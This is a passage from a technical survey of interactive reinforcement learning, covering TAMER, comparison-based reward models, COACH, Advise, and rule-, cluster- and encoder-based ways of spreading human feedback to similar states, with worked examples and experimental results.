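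Newer results suggest that comparisons are more efficient than such values of κ imply. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same guarantee for comparisons as for a numerical reward at the end of each episode. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) studies a simpler problem without a sequence of states. It avoids the unfavourable dependence on κ and concludes that learning from comparisons is as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly.

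An agent can also decide after each episode whether to ask for a comparison. In *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, Wu and Sun (2023) have the agent draw pairs of reward models that are plausible given the answers so far. It asks the person only if the models in a pair disagree, on average, by more than a threshold about how the clips compare. A lower threshold means more questions and less reward lost during learning. Over T episodes, the number of questions grows like T^(2β) and the lost reward like T^(1−β), where the designer picks β between 0 and 1/2. A known lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off in the worst case. For 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants, β = 1/4 gives 100 questions and a loss of 1,000, while β = 1/2 gives 10,000 questions and a loss of 100.

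Wu and Sun's limit on the number of questions also grows with d⁴. The same theorem applies to a table, whose d is much larger because it has one feature for each state-action pair.

An agent can need few human answers per environment step without generalising from them. The agent in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024) fits a reward model to comparisons, then keeps it fixed for T policy updates, which need new experience but no new answers. Comparisons therefore make up only about 1/T of the samples, or 0.5% to 2% for the values of T in the experiment. But the experiment used a separate feature for each of 110 combinations of state and action, so an answer couldn't affect any combination that appeared in neither clip. The settings called for 2,500 comparisons in each of 30 rounds, a total of 75,000 for 110 combinations.

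### Which questions to ask

In the corridor, an agent with a table corrects exactly three cells with any three judgements, as long as it never repeats a question. With the tilings, judgements at cells 50, 51 and 52 make only 35 predictions positive, because the first leaves no error for the second and third to correct. Three different cells picked at random make about 68 predictions positive on average, and three well-chosen cells make all 100 positive. When feedback spreads, the agent has to avoid similar questions as well as exact repeats.

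If answers are noisy, repeating a question still helps a little, and for a linear model we can calculate how much. Let V be the identity matrix plus the sum of x xᵀ over all questions so far, where x is the feature vector of a question. The determinant of V grows as the answers narrow down the weights, and a new question x multiplies it by 1 + xᵀV⁻¹x. With two features, a first question about (1, 0) doubles the determinant. Asking it a second time multiplies the determinant by 1.5, and an eleventh time by only 1.09. A question about (0, 1) would still double it.

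Schlaginhaufen and colleagues choose comparisons by this rule, with the difference between two clips' features as x. The agent collects a batch of clips first, so several people can answer at the same time. They tested the rule on a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, and computed the answers from the task's own reward. The agent that used the rule performed best and needed significantly fewer comparisons than the versions without it.

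Some preferences can be inferred by logic as well as from features. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, consistency requires that they prefer A to C. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that learning from comparisons among K items takes on the order of K² log K comparisons for random pairs and K log K for well-chosen ones, a factor of 100 for 100 items. To achieve that saving, the system needs reliable, consistent answers and must see each one before choosing the next question, which projects that send out comparisons in large batches can't do.

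The measured benefits of choosing which states to ask about vary widely. Zhang and colleagues found large savings in their mazes. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated robot arm learned to pick up a cube with help from a simulated expert. Asking all the time used 26.6% of the feedback budget, asking only when progress stalled used 13.2%, and asking at random moments used 12.6%. All three agents always succeeded in the end, so the experiment gives no evidence that picking the moment saved feedback compared with asking at random. The paper attributes this to the task being easy, with a state of only two numbers, so that many questions are about equally helpful. The method also chooses only when to ask and doesn't search for the most informative state.

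Choosing which states to ask about can help even a tabular agent, because some decisions matter more than others. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained tabular agents with four simulated trainers of varying reliability. After an episode, the agent asked about the actions it was least sure were best. Compared with asking at random, this increased the area under the learning curve, the paper's measure of learning, by 0.3% in a taxi game with many workable routes and by 38% in the most constrained version of a game about crossing a frozen lake. In a diabetes simulator, three virtual patients spent 5 to 8 percentage points more time in the healthy blood sugar range.

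Their explanation for the weak result in the taxi game applies more generally. When several actions are equally good, the agent stays unsure which is best, although the choice makes no difference. An agent that asks whenever it is unsure of the answer can waste questions on cases that the person finds just as hard to decide. Kong and Yang's rule and Wu and Sun's are less prone to this because they measure disagreement between candidate functions, which shrinks as the agent asks more questions, even if the person's answers stay divided.

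Questions also differ in how long they take to answer. The system in *Beyond Labels* can ask a person to rank several items or pick out an example, which conveys more than a single label but may take more effort. It chooses each question partly by how much effort that type requires, and this saved time in a test on classifying words by sentiment.

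## Choosing which function to fit to the feedback

Feedback can only spread to similar states through something the agent predicts, and designers have tried several options. Suppose the car in Mountain Car is rolling left through the bottom of the valley, the agent pushes left, and the trainer presses the key for "good". The agent could use this key press to predict the trainer's future ratings, infer a reward, raise an estimate of long-term value, or make the push more likely. "Good" means something different in each case. Kaufmann and colleagues describe TAMER as treating feedback as a sample of an action's long-term value under the best policy. COACH, a later method, treats it as a sample of how much better the action is than what the agent usually does.

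### Predicting the trainer's ratings

TAMER fits a *feedback model*, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts what the trainer would say about action a in state s. The agent repeats four steps:

1. It adds up the trainer's key presses since the last step to get h. If there were none, it skips to step 4.
2. It works out how likely each recent step is to be the one the trainer meant, and averages the steps' features using these probabilities as weights.
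3. It compares h with the model's prediction for the averaged features, and corrects the model by gradient descent.
4. It predicts the rating of every action in the current state and takes the one with the highest rating.

For step 2, the designer chooses a probability density f for the delay between an event and the key press. A step that began tᵢ seconds ago and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds ago gets the credit

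cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

Knox and Stone used a window of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds in Mountain Car, so a key press at the end of a 150-millisecond step gives that step no credit, the one before it 25%, and the two before that 37.5% each. If the agent began pushing left 0.3 seconds before the key press, three quarters of the credit goes to its earlier actions. In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, so the trainer could rate single actions and this calculation was unnecessary.

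The "good" raises the predicted rating of "push left" at similar positions and velocities. It can also change the agent's behaviour where it barely changes the prediction. If all ratings start at zero and each action has its own features, even a tiny positive rating makes "push left" the highest-rated action. Gaussian features never quite reach zero, so one "good" can make the agent push left almost everywhere until the trainer objects.

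The trainer also makes the agent explore by objecting to its actions. Each "bad" lowers an action's rating, and eventually another action is rated higher. Knox and Stone found that the agent explored enough in both games by always taking the top-rated action. This doesn't work if the trainer doesn't know of a better action, because the agent then has no reason to try it.

The main argument for a feedback model is that it makes learning easier. The trainer has already thought about where an action leads, so the agent can treat the rating as a label and doesn't have to work out the long-term consequences itself. It can also keep using the model after the trainer has left. However, the trainer has to convey what to do in each kind of situation, not just the goal.

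A feedback model can misrank actions when the trainer's standards change. Knox and Stone expected people to raise their standards as the agent improved, so they wanted a learner that could adapt to changing ratings. But an agent that always takes the top-rated action gets new ratings only for that action, while the alternatives keep their old ones. If the trainer becomes less generous, the top action's rating can fall below an alternative's, even though the alternative is no better than before.

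*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* demonstrates this with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. Using TAMER, the trainer taught it to stay put when it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. The training for staying used many rapid rewards that added up to a large signal. When the robot was shown both objects, it correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. This can happen because praise lowers an action's rating when it is weaker than the model predicted. For example, if the model predicts 5 for staying and 3 for driving, a single reward of 1 for staying gives an error of −4, and a step that corrects more than half of that error takes the rating for staying below 3.

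### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people two clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Instead of "good", the trainer would say "I prefer the clip in which the car pushes left". The system fits a reward model r̂(s, a) using the Bradley–Terry formula. The predicted probability P that the person prefers clip A to clip B is 1/(1 + exp(−D)), where D is now the total predicted reward of A minus that of B.

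Training raises the probability P that the model gives to the person's choices, by minimising the sum of −ln P over all comparisons. If the person calls the clips equally good, each clip counts as half preferred. The system discards pairs that the person can't compare.

Suppose clip A shows the car pushing left for ten steps, clip B shows it coasting for ten steps, and the model still predicts zero everywhere. The formula then gives a probability of one half that the person prefers A. When the person picks A, the correction credits all ten of its steps equally, because the choice doesn't show which ones mattered.

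People sometimes click on the wrong clip, even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. This assumption limits the loss from any one answer to about 3. Without it, a wrong click on a pair whose predicted rewards differ by 20 would add about 20 to the loss, and training would distort many other predictions to reduce it.

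The agent uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the sum of predicted rewards over time, whereas a TAMER agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The person therefore only has to recognise better behaviour, and the agent can work out how to produce it. While the agent acts and trains on the predicted rewards, the system picks pairs of clips from its behaviour for the person to compare and keeps fitting the model to the growing set of answers.

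This arrangement saves the person a lot of work because the reward model labels every later step, including the vast majority that nobody watches. Kaufmann and colleagues note that designers can also test the reward model separately from the agent.

However, a comparison changes behaviour only after the agent has trained on the new rewards, whereas a TAMER agent can act differently at the next step. Because the reward also keeps changing during training, Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and had worked well with changing rewards in earlier studies. The agent looks for behaviour with a high predicted reward, so it tends to find cases where the model's generalisation overestimates the reward. Collecting comparisons throughout training gives the person a chance to correct these errors.

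Comparisons have an advantage over ratings when a trainer's standards rise. The trainer may no longer call either clip "good" but can still prefer the same one. The formula depends only on the difference between the two totals, so it doesn't require a measure of the trainer's strictness. A change in what the trainer wants is more serious, because old and new answers then contradict each other.

### Using feedback as a reward

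An agent can also count each "good" as a reward of +1 and learn long-term values from it. Q-learning, a standard method, makes the following update after every step, where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [h + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

If the agent fits Q with a function, the signal spreads through shared features, as it does in a feedback model. It also spreads backwards in time, because each update includes the value of the next state. In Mountain Car, praise for pushing left eventually raises the value of the earlier actions that brought the car to that point, even if its position and velocity were quite different then.

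In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal used a table version of this method. They asked 18 people to teach a simulated kitchen robot to bake a cake, a task with about 10,000 states. With their step size of 0.3 and γ of 0.75, a first "+1" raises the judged entry from 0 to 0.3. The next time the agent takes the same route, the entry for the preceding action rises by 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07. On the third pass, the entry for the action before that rises by about 0.015.

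If the trainer keeps praising the same action, the value n steps earlier settles at γⁿ times the value of the praise, where γ is the discount factor. Ten steps earlier, that is 6% of the praise's value if γ is 0.75 and 90% if γ is 0.99. The discount factor therefore sets how far feedback spreads back in time, much as tile width sets how far it spreads between similar states.

Spreading feedback through time causes trouble if the trainer rewards progress rather than success. Suppose every step towards a goal earns 1, other steps earn nothing, and the episode ends at the goal. One step away from the goal, finishing earns 1. Stepping away and back for ever earns γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, or γ/(1 − γ²), which is more than 1 once γ exceeds about 0.62. With a γ of 0.99, it is worth about 50, so an agent that maximises praise learns to avoid the goal.

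Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such loops "positive circuits". In their test on a small grid, 86.6% of trainers created them. Thomaz and colleagues had already found that about 70% of the rewards people gave were positive, and that most people leaned towards praise even before the robot was doing well. Designers seem to have adapted to the problem without naming it. Most of the earlier systems that Knox and Stone list used a γ between 0.7 and 0.9, while values below 0.9 are rare for programmed rewards. TAMER is the extreme case, with γ set to 0, so the predicted rating is also the value.

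Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) argue in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that Q-learning does find the trainer's intended policy if right actions earn 1 and wrong ones 0. Their argument relies on rewards that never end. Knox and Stone similarly let the task continue by sending the agent back to the start when it reached the goal, so that finishing no longer cut off its rewards. With this change, VI-TAMER, a version of TAMER that learned long-term values, worked well even with a γ of 0.99.

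This approach is harder, but it lets trainers convey more general information. Knox and Stone found evidence that a high γ helped trainers communicate where the goal was, not just which steps led there. An agent that knows the goal can act sensibly in states it hasn't visited and find a new route when the old one is blocked. But VI-TAMER needed a model of how actions change the state, and it updated all 30 states of the grid about 40 times per step. When the agent mainly updated states near its current one, performance fell, even in the continuing task. Updating every state is rarely feasible in large problems, where function approximators are most useful.

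People also don't use rewards the way Q-learning assumes. In the kitchen, 15 of the 18 participants gave rewards to the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf, apparently to tell the robot what to pick up next. Q-learning credits such a reward to whatever the robot has just done. A pause in feedback can mislead the agent too. TAMER makes no update when the trainer is silent, but here silence is a reward of zero, so a well-learned action loses value when the trainer stops praising it. (In the kitchen, participants actually gave more rewards per action over the first three quarters of training, seemingly because they saw that it helped.)

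If the environment has its own reward, the designer must also decide where to add human input. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), a survey, distinguishes four places: the reward, the value function, the policy and the individual decision. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) compared eight ways of using a trained feedback model to help a value learner in Mountain Car. The best method added the predicted ratings to the values only when choosing an action, and reduced their influence over time. Initialising the value function with the ratings helped much less. Adding the predicted rating as an extra feature made learning worse than using no human input, perhaps because changing that feature's weight alters the values of all states.

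A variant that used the ratings only to evaluate states had the least effect. This suggests that people's ratings mainly compare the actions available in a state and carry little information about whether the state itself is good. The evidence is limited, since the comparison used two feedback models and one task, and the trainers may have adapted to TAMER. Still, it favours methods that treat feedback as information about which action to take.

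### Changing the policy directly

COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, leaves out predicted ratings and rewards. The agent has a policy π(s, a), which gives the probability of each action, and feedback changes the policy's weights θ directly. If the trainer gives feedback f for action a in state s, the update is

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here ∇π(s, a) is the list of derivatives of the action's probability with respect to the weights. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. The agent takes some actions more often than others and so gets more feedback on them, and dividing by π(s, a) compensates for this.

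A common kind of policy gives each action a score that is linear in the state's features φ, and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of the score. Praise for "push left" in state s then changes the score of "push left" in another state s′ by

α × f × (1 − π(s, a)) × φ(s)·φ(s′)

As in a feedback model, the inner product of features determines how the feedback spreads. But the feedback also changes the scores of the other actions. If all three actions in Mountain Car are equally likely, feedback of "good" that raises the score of "push left" by two units lowers the other two scores by one unit each.

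COACH assumes that feedback reflects the action's *advantage*,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the average value of the actions in s, weighted by how often the agent takes them. The advantage says how much better the action is than the agent's current behaviour. In the earlier example, pushing left was worth −60 and pushing right −90. If the agent chooses each half the time, V is −75 and pushing left has an advantage of 15. Once the agent pushes left 90% of the time, V is −63 and the advantage is only 3. A trainer who gives this kind of feedback will praise an action less and less as the agent adopts it.

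The same action can even go from good to bad. Suppose leaving the engine off is worth −70. Its advantage is about 20 while the agent nearly always pushes right, but about −10 once the agent nearly always pushes left. Feedback that changes with the agent's behaviour in this way is called *policy-dependent feedback*, and people gave it in the virtual-dog experiment. On a scale from −50 to 50, they scored the same first step 9.8 on average after bad behaviour and −18.3 after passable behaviour. TAMER would fit these numbers as ratings of one action. COACH uses them as instructions to do more or less of it, so even weak praise makes the action more likely, and silence changes nothing.

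To allow for the trainer's reaction time, COACH applies feedback to what the agent did a fixed number of steps ago. It also keeps an *eligibility trace*, a fading sum of past gradients that lets one signal affect a series of actions. The TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds and had two traces. The one for ordinary feedback lost half its weight in about 0.45 seconds. The one for a special strong reward took almost four minutes, so the trainer could reward a whole manoeuvre at its end.

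The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but not the two that the trainer taught in stages, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. The test shows that COACH can work on a real robot. It doesn't show how well ordinary users would do, because the only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who knew how to exploit COACH. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to deep networks that learn from raw images in Minecraft.

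The factor 1 − π(s, a) weakens feedback on actions the agent is already likely to take. If the agent takes a wrong action 99% of the time, a "bad" lowers that action's score only 1/67 as much as it would if all three actions were equally likely. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) warns that scaling feedback by the policy's gradient can make a confident policy hard to correct. The TurtleBot version avoided this by changing the scores directly.

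Shah and colleagues found another problem with COACH: it ignores the discount factor because it gives early and late steps equal weight. This can lead to a suboptimal policy if the trainer gives immediate rewards or marks actions as right and wrong. In their example, one route gives more reward in the long run and the other gives more immediately. The second is better when γ is below 0.6, but COACH still learns the first. Their version, E-COACH, multiplies the feedback at step t by γᵗ. They prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback if the feedback is consistent, though in general only to a local optimum.

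### Counting labels separately

Advise, from Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, also treats feedback as information about the policy but doesn't fit a function to it. For each state and action, the agent counts "right" and "wrong" labels, and Δ is the first number minus the second. If the trainer labels an action correctly with probability C, the probability that the action is optimal is

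C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

For a trainer who is right 80% of the time, one "right" label gives a probability of 80% and two give 94%. If the trainer is right only 55% of the time, it takes 14 more "right" labels than "wrong" ones to reach 94%. The formula therefore gives less weight to unreliable feedback.

This version judges each action independently. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that the trainer has exactly one optimal action in mind, so that praise for one action counts against the others. The probability of action a is then proportional to

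C^(Δ for a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for the other actions)

In Mountain Car, if the 80% trainer labels "push left" correct once, that action gets a probability of two thirds and each alternative gets one sixth. The agent multiplies these probabilities by those it has learned from the environment's reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If it had learned probabilities of 60% for pushing right, 30% for pushing left and 10% for leaving the engine off, the label changes them to 63% for left and 32% for right. In a state without labels, the feedback gives every action the same probability, so the agent relies entirely on its own experience.

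Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They compared it with three methods that turn labels into numerical rewards and use them to change either the environment's reward or the choice of action. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than it would without feedback. When the teacher was always right but commented on only one action in ten, Advise scored 0.21 in Pac-Man and 0.16 in Frogger, while the best alternatives scored 0.16 and 0.04. When the teacher commented on every action but was right only 55% of the time, the feedback had almost no effect on Advise, which scored −0.01 in Pac-Man and 0.02 in Frogger. The alternatives scored between −0.33 and −2.87 in Pac-Man.

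The comparison somewhat favoured Advise, which received the true value of C while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect feedback. Even so, Advise didn't always win. With a teacher who commented half the time and was right 80% of the time, one alternative scored 0.25 in Pac-Man, while Advise scored 0.13.

Advise stores its feedback in a table, so a label in one state doesn't change its estimates for the others. A larger version of Frogger had 33,360 states and five actions, or 166,800 counts to fill. Giving each a single label would take 139 hours at one label every three seconds. Advise still sped up learning there, but the simulated teacher labelled about half of all actions over 50,000 episodes. Even if each episode had just five actions, that would be 125,000 labels.

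A designer could keep Advise's method of combining feedback with experience but replace the counts with a function that predicts whether the trainer would say "right". The agent would then have predictions for unlabelled states, but the formula would no longer measure exactly how much evidence supports them. *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance* (2021) replaces numerical signals with advice in words, partly in the hope that language will apply to many states.

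The table compares the five methods. It assumes that all except Advise use a function approximator.

| Method | What the agent approximates | What one "good" changes | Effect of rising standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | The trainer's rating of each action | Ratings of that action in similar states | High: weaker praise can lower a rating, though silence changes nothing |
| Reward model from comparisons | The reward for each step | Rewards for steps similar to those in either clip, then behaviour after more training | Low, if the trainer still prefers the same clip |
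| Feedback as reward in Q-learning | Long-term value | Values in similar states and, over time, values of the actions leading there | High: both weaker praise and silence can lower values |
| COACH | The probability of each action | Probabilities of all actions in similar states | Low, if feedback reflects improvement on current behaviour |
| Advise | Nothing, as it keeps separate counts | Probabilities of the actions in that state only | Moderate to high: old labels keep their full weight until new ones cancel them |

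## Choosing what counts as a similar state

Whichever function an agent fits to the feedback, it needs a way to tell which states are similar enough to share a judgement. A designer can write features, a trainer can state rules, or people can answer questions about what is alike. A clustering algorithm or a neural network can also learn similarity from data. Each method determines how widely feedback spreads to other states, and how widely it should spread depends on how much feedback the agent will get.

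### The trade-off in generalisation width

Suppose a person judges two states equally often, and a fraction κ of each correction reaches the other state. If the current errors are e₁ and e₂ and the steps are small, one judgement of each state changes the errors by about

−α(e₁ + κe₂) and −α(e₂ + κe₁)

Adding and subtracting these shows that e₁ + e₂ shrinks 1 + κ times as fast as it would in a table, and e₁ − e₂ shrinks 1 − κ times as fast. The agent therefore learns what the two states have in common sooner than it would with a table, and how they differ later. If κ is 0.5, it learns the common part 1.5 times as fast and the difference half as fast. If κ is 0.9, the factors are 1.9 and 0.1. If κ is 1, both states always get the same correction, so the agent never learns the difference.

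Adding more states that share corrections lets the agent learn what they have in common faster, without further slowing how it learns their differences. If a correction to any one of 20 states also changes each of the others by half as much, the agent learns the common part 10.5 times as fast as it would with a table, and the differences half as fast.

A broad definition of similarity suits an agent that will get only a few judgements, provided that the person would judge most of the similar states alike. With plenty of feedback, the agent soon learns what the judgements of similar states have in common, and its remaining errors come mostly from the differences between those states, so a narrow definition works better.

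### Hand-written features and similarities

In *Leveraging human knowledge in tabular reinforcement learning*, Rosenfeld, Cohen and colleagues (2018) tested how well people can describe similarity in advance, using 48 computer science students and three experienced programmers. The students had 45 minutes per method to write code that would help an agent learn a game faster than it would with a plain table.

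In one method, state abstraction, the student wrote a function that reduced each state to a simpler description, and all states with the same description shared one table entry. This is a crude, hand-made function approximator, with κ equal to 1 for all the states it merges.

Another method kept the full table but added a similarity function σ, which gives any two combinations of state and action a number between 0 and 1. After trying action a in state s, the agent updates every entry with a positive similarity:

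Q(s̃, ã) ← Q(s̃, ã) + α σ(s, a, s̃, ã) δ

Here δ is the error for the action the agent just tried, and σ plays the same role as κ. The values are still stored in a table, but each experience now changes other entries too, as it would with shared weights.

The third method, reward shaping, leaves similarity alone and adds small rewards for progress, such as moving towards a target.

Sixteen students worked on a simple soccer game with about 41,000 state-action combinations. Another 16 worked on Pursuit, which has two predators chasing a prey and about 46 million combinations. In soccer, both kinds of student agent came with a basic shaping reward, so the students didn't write their own.

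| Agent | Soccer: games won during training | Soccer: games won after training | Pursuit: steps to catch the prey during training | Pursuit: steps after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 60.8% | 72.5% | 144 | 36 |
| State abstraction | 42.7% | 47.7% | 132 | 55 |
| Hand-coded similarities | 68.2% | 74.5% | 110 | 33 |
| Reward shaping | – | – | 45 | 25 |
| Shaping and similarities | – | – | 37 | 29 |

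In soccer, the hand-made approximators made learning worse. Only three of the 16 beat the table during training, and none did afterwards. Every student's similarity function did better than the same student's abstraction. The difference between merging states and calling them similar may explain this. An agent can never learn to tell merged states apart, whereas in the two-state example any similarity below 1 only delays learning to tell them apart. But some students may just have left out information that mattered.

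Half of the students' similarity functions relied on ordinary distance, mostly by moving one or both players across the field and treating larger shifts as less similar. The functions also contained ideas that a distance measure would miss. Seven students mirrored the field, so an experience near one edge also updated the matching position near the other.

The averages for Pursuit are less reliable because they seem to leave out the worst agents. Five of the 16 abstractions failed outright, and every failed agent did at least four times worse than the table. Reward shaping was clearly the most effective single method in Pursuit, and most students only had to reward the predators for moving towards the prey. Students also found similarities more mentally demanding, rating them 71 out of 100, compared with 60 for abstraction and 44 for shaping.

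The group that worked on Super Mario, a far more complex game than Pursuit, mostly failed. Of their 48 agents, 34 did no better than the baseline, and all three methods did worse than it on average. Rosenfeld and colleagues blame the time limit. The Mario expert spent about two and a half hours on similarities and beat the baseline. The other two experts also succeeded with every method, though abstraction helped least in all three games. In an earlier paper with the same title, Rosenfeld, Taylor and Kraus (2017) report that the soccer expert's similarities updated 66 entries per step on average.

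All these agents learned from the game's own rewards, without human feedback. So although the results are evidence about how well designers can describe similarity, they don't measure how many human judgements a good description would save. They also provide little evidence about linear models or neural networks, which can treat two states as similar without merging them.

### Rules stated by the trainer

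A trainer can state where a piece of advice applies instead of relying on the designer's features. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) first had the agent remember advice, and then let the trainer give it as a rule.

Many interactive agents follow a suggested action once and then discard it. A *persistent* agent stores the suggestion and can follow it again when it returns to the same state. Bignold and colleagues tested this in Mountain Car, dividing position and velocity into 20 intervals each, for 400 cells. Their simulated trainer gave advice on 47% of steps, and the advice was right 95% of the time. Both rates came from an earlier trial with people.

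An agent that stores advice also stores the mistakes in it. An agent that always obeyed its stored advice learned quickly at first, but as wrong suggestions accumulated, the car could no longer build up enough speed to leave the valley. Bignold and colleagues therefore used *probabilistic policy reuse*, in which the agent follows stored advice with a probability that starts at 80% and falls by 5% each episode, and otherwise relies on what it has learned itself. With this change, the agent learned the task almost immediately and kept performing well.

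The persistent agent received 255 suggestions on average, compared with 134,590 for the agent that discarded them. This comparison overstates the benefit of persistence, because the simulated trainer never advised the persistent agent twice about the same cell but kept advising the other agent throughout training. When the trainer was right only 47% of the time, persistence made performance worse because the agent repeated bad advice.

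Rules reduced the count much further. In Mountain Car, two are enough:

- If the velocity is above zero, push right.
- If the velocity is zero or below, push left.

With these two inputs, the agent did about as well as one that received 254 suggestions for individual cells. In a simulated driving task with 11,520 combinations of state and action, an agent given two rules for steering away from obstacles did as well as one given 232 suggestions.

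A rule applies advice fully in every state where its condition holds and not at all elsewhere, so it can cover half of all states and still stop exactly at zero velocity. A similarity based on distance, as with the tiles and Gaussian features discussed earlier, would have to be very narrow to stop that sharply.

Bignold and colleagues used *ripple-down rules*, a decision tree that trainers build through corrections, so they don't have to write a consistent set of rules from scratch. The system stores each rule with the state that prompted it. When the trainer disagrees with an action that came from an earlier rule, the system shows the current state next to the stored one. The trainer names a difference between the two and suggests a new action, and the system adds these as an exception to the earlier rule.

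By Bignold and colleagues' counts, rules save time in Mountain Car if each takes less than 127 times as long as suggesting one action. That is a wide margin, but they didn't measure how long it takes to think of a rule, and their simulated trainer already had the right ones. A real trainer has to know the rule and be able to put it into words. A condition on the pixels of a camera image is usually hard to put into words, unlike "velocity above zero".

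Rules with a limited scope can also mislead the agent. When the trainer knew only what to do at the bottom of the valley, the agent ended up performing worse than one with no help. Bignold and colleagues suspect that it was too slow to stop relying on the advice.

### Clusters of states

If nobody can state a rule for which states are similar, an algorithm can group them. In *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments*, Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2021) used k-means clustering, which places k centres among a sample of states and assigns each state to the nearest centre. In their method, *broad-persistent advising*, the agent stores advice for a whole cluster and can reuse it in any state in that cluster.

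They chose the number of clusters, k, with the elbow method, which adds clusters until another one no longer improves the fit much. This gave only three clusters for Cart-Pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and four for a simulated household robot that sees 64-by-64 colour images.

K-means groups states with similar numerical values, and the elbow method is used to choose the number of groups based on how tightly the states cluster. Neither method uses what the adviser would recommend. In Cart-Pole, the cart can move 2.4 units from the centre, while the pole can tilt only about 0.26 radians before the episode ends. Unless the designer rescales these variables, the tilt hardly affects which cluster a state belongs to, although it matters a great deal for which way to push.

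Even so, reusing advice helped a little. With a simulated adviser as reliable as the one in Bignold's Mountain Car test, the Cart-Pole agent reached its final performance about 100 episodes earlier than an agent that discarded advice. The household robot also improved slightly earlier. The coarse clusters probably did little harm because the agent soon stopped reusing advice. The chance of reuse fell by 5% at every step, and Nguyen and colleagues say the agent in effect remembered advice for only a few steps. They warn that keeping advice longer with so few clusters could cause many wrong actions and prevent the agent from converging.

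The experiment doesn't show a clear reduction in human feedback. The adviser gave advice on about 47% of steps whether or not the agent reused it, which in Cart-Pole came to 41,832 inputs with reuse and 40,976 without. The agent converged earlier with reuse, which suggests that it needed fewer inputs to reach a given level of performance, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report that number. At one suggestion every three seconds, either total would take a person about 35 hours.

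To save feedback, the agent has to stop asking for advice when it already has relevant advice. *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Bignold and colleagues, 2022) recommends this, but only once the system can judge similarity well enough. With two to four clusters of states, an agent that stopped asking would learn only a few actions from its adviser.

### Learned encoders

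Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, replaced the clusters with a neural network. Their encoder turns the last 16 states into a short list of numbers, and the agent stores each piece of advice with the list for the moment when it received it. When no advice arrives, the agent can search its memory in three steps:

1. It looks for stored lists whose cosine similarity to the current one exceeds a threshold. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.
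2. It takes the five most similar memories and combines their actions, by majority vote if there are only a few possible actions and by averaging if actions are continuous.
3. It checks that the five actions agree well enough, and otherwise ignores them.

Liang and Cruz compared this with exact matching and k-means in four tasks. Two were Cart-Pole and Inverted Pendulum, a similar task with continuous actions. The other two used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with 105 state variables. In one of the Ant tasks, the agent couldn't observe two of the robot's velocities. Liang and Cruz tried two kinds of encoder, LSTM and Mamba, named after their network designs. The table gives the average number of times the agent reused stored advice.

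| How the agent matched states | Cart-Pole | Inverted Pendulum | Ant | Ant with hidden velocities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clusters | 6,032 | 5,892 | 141,952 | 73,990 |
| LSTM encoder | 28,025 | 16,553 | 119,721 | 63,288 |
| Mamba encoder | 27,737 | 17,813 | 127,132 | 99,505 |

The first row confirms that exact matching is nearly useless with continuous states.

The other rows are harder to interpret because more reuse isn't better in itself. A system that treated all states as identical would reuse advice most often, but the advice would be the least useful. In Ant, the elbow method selected two clusters. Once both contain advice, every later state has a match, so the agent reuses advice very often. But the robot has to coordinate eight joint torques to walk, and advice from one moment of a stride will often be wrong at another. Agents using the encoders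 found matches less often in Ant but learned faster early in training.

The counts also reflect differences other than the measure of similarity. Stored advice faded more slowly with the encoders than with the clusters. In Cart-Pole, the cluster version used Nguyen's original scheme, in which the agent consults the memory only when it would otherwise explore at random.

Liang and Cruz also varied the similarity threshold in Ant. A lower threshold let the agent use more of its stored advice, which improved early performance. But the agent later kept using advice that no longer suited its situation, which prevented it from converging.

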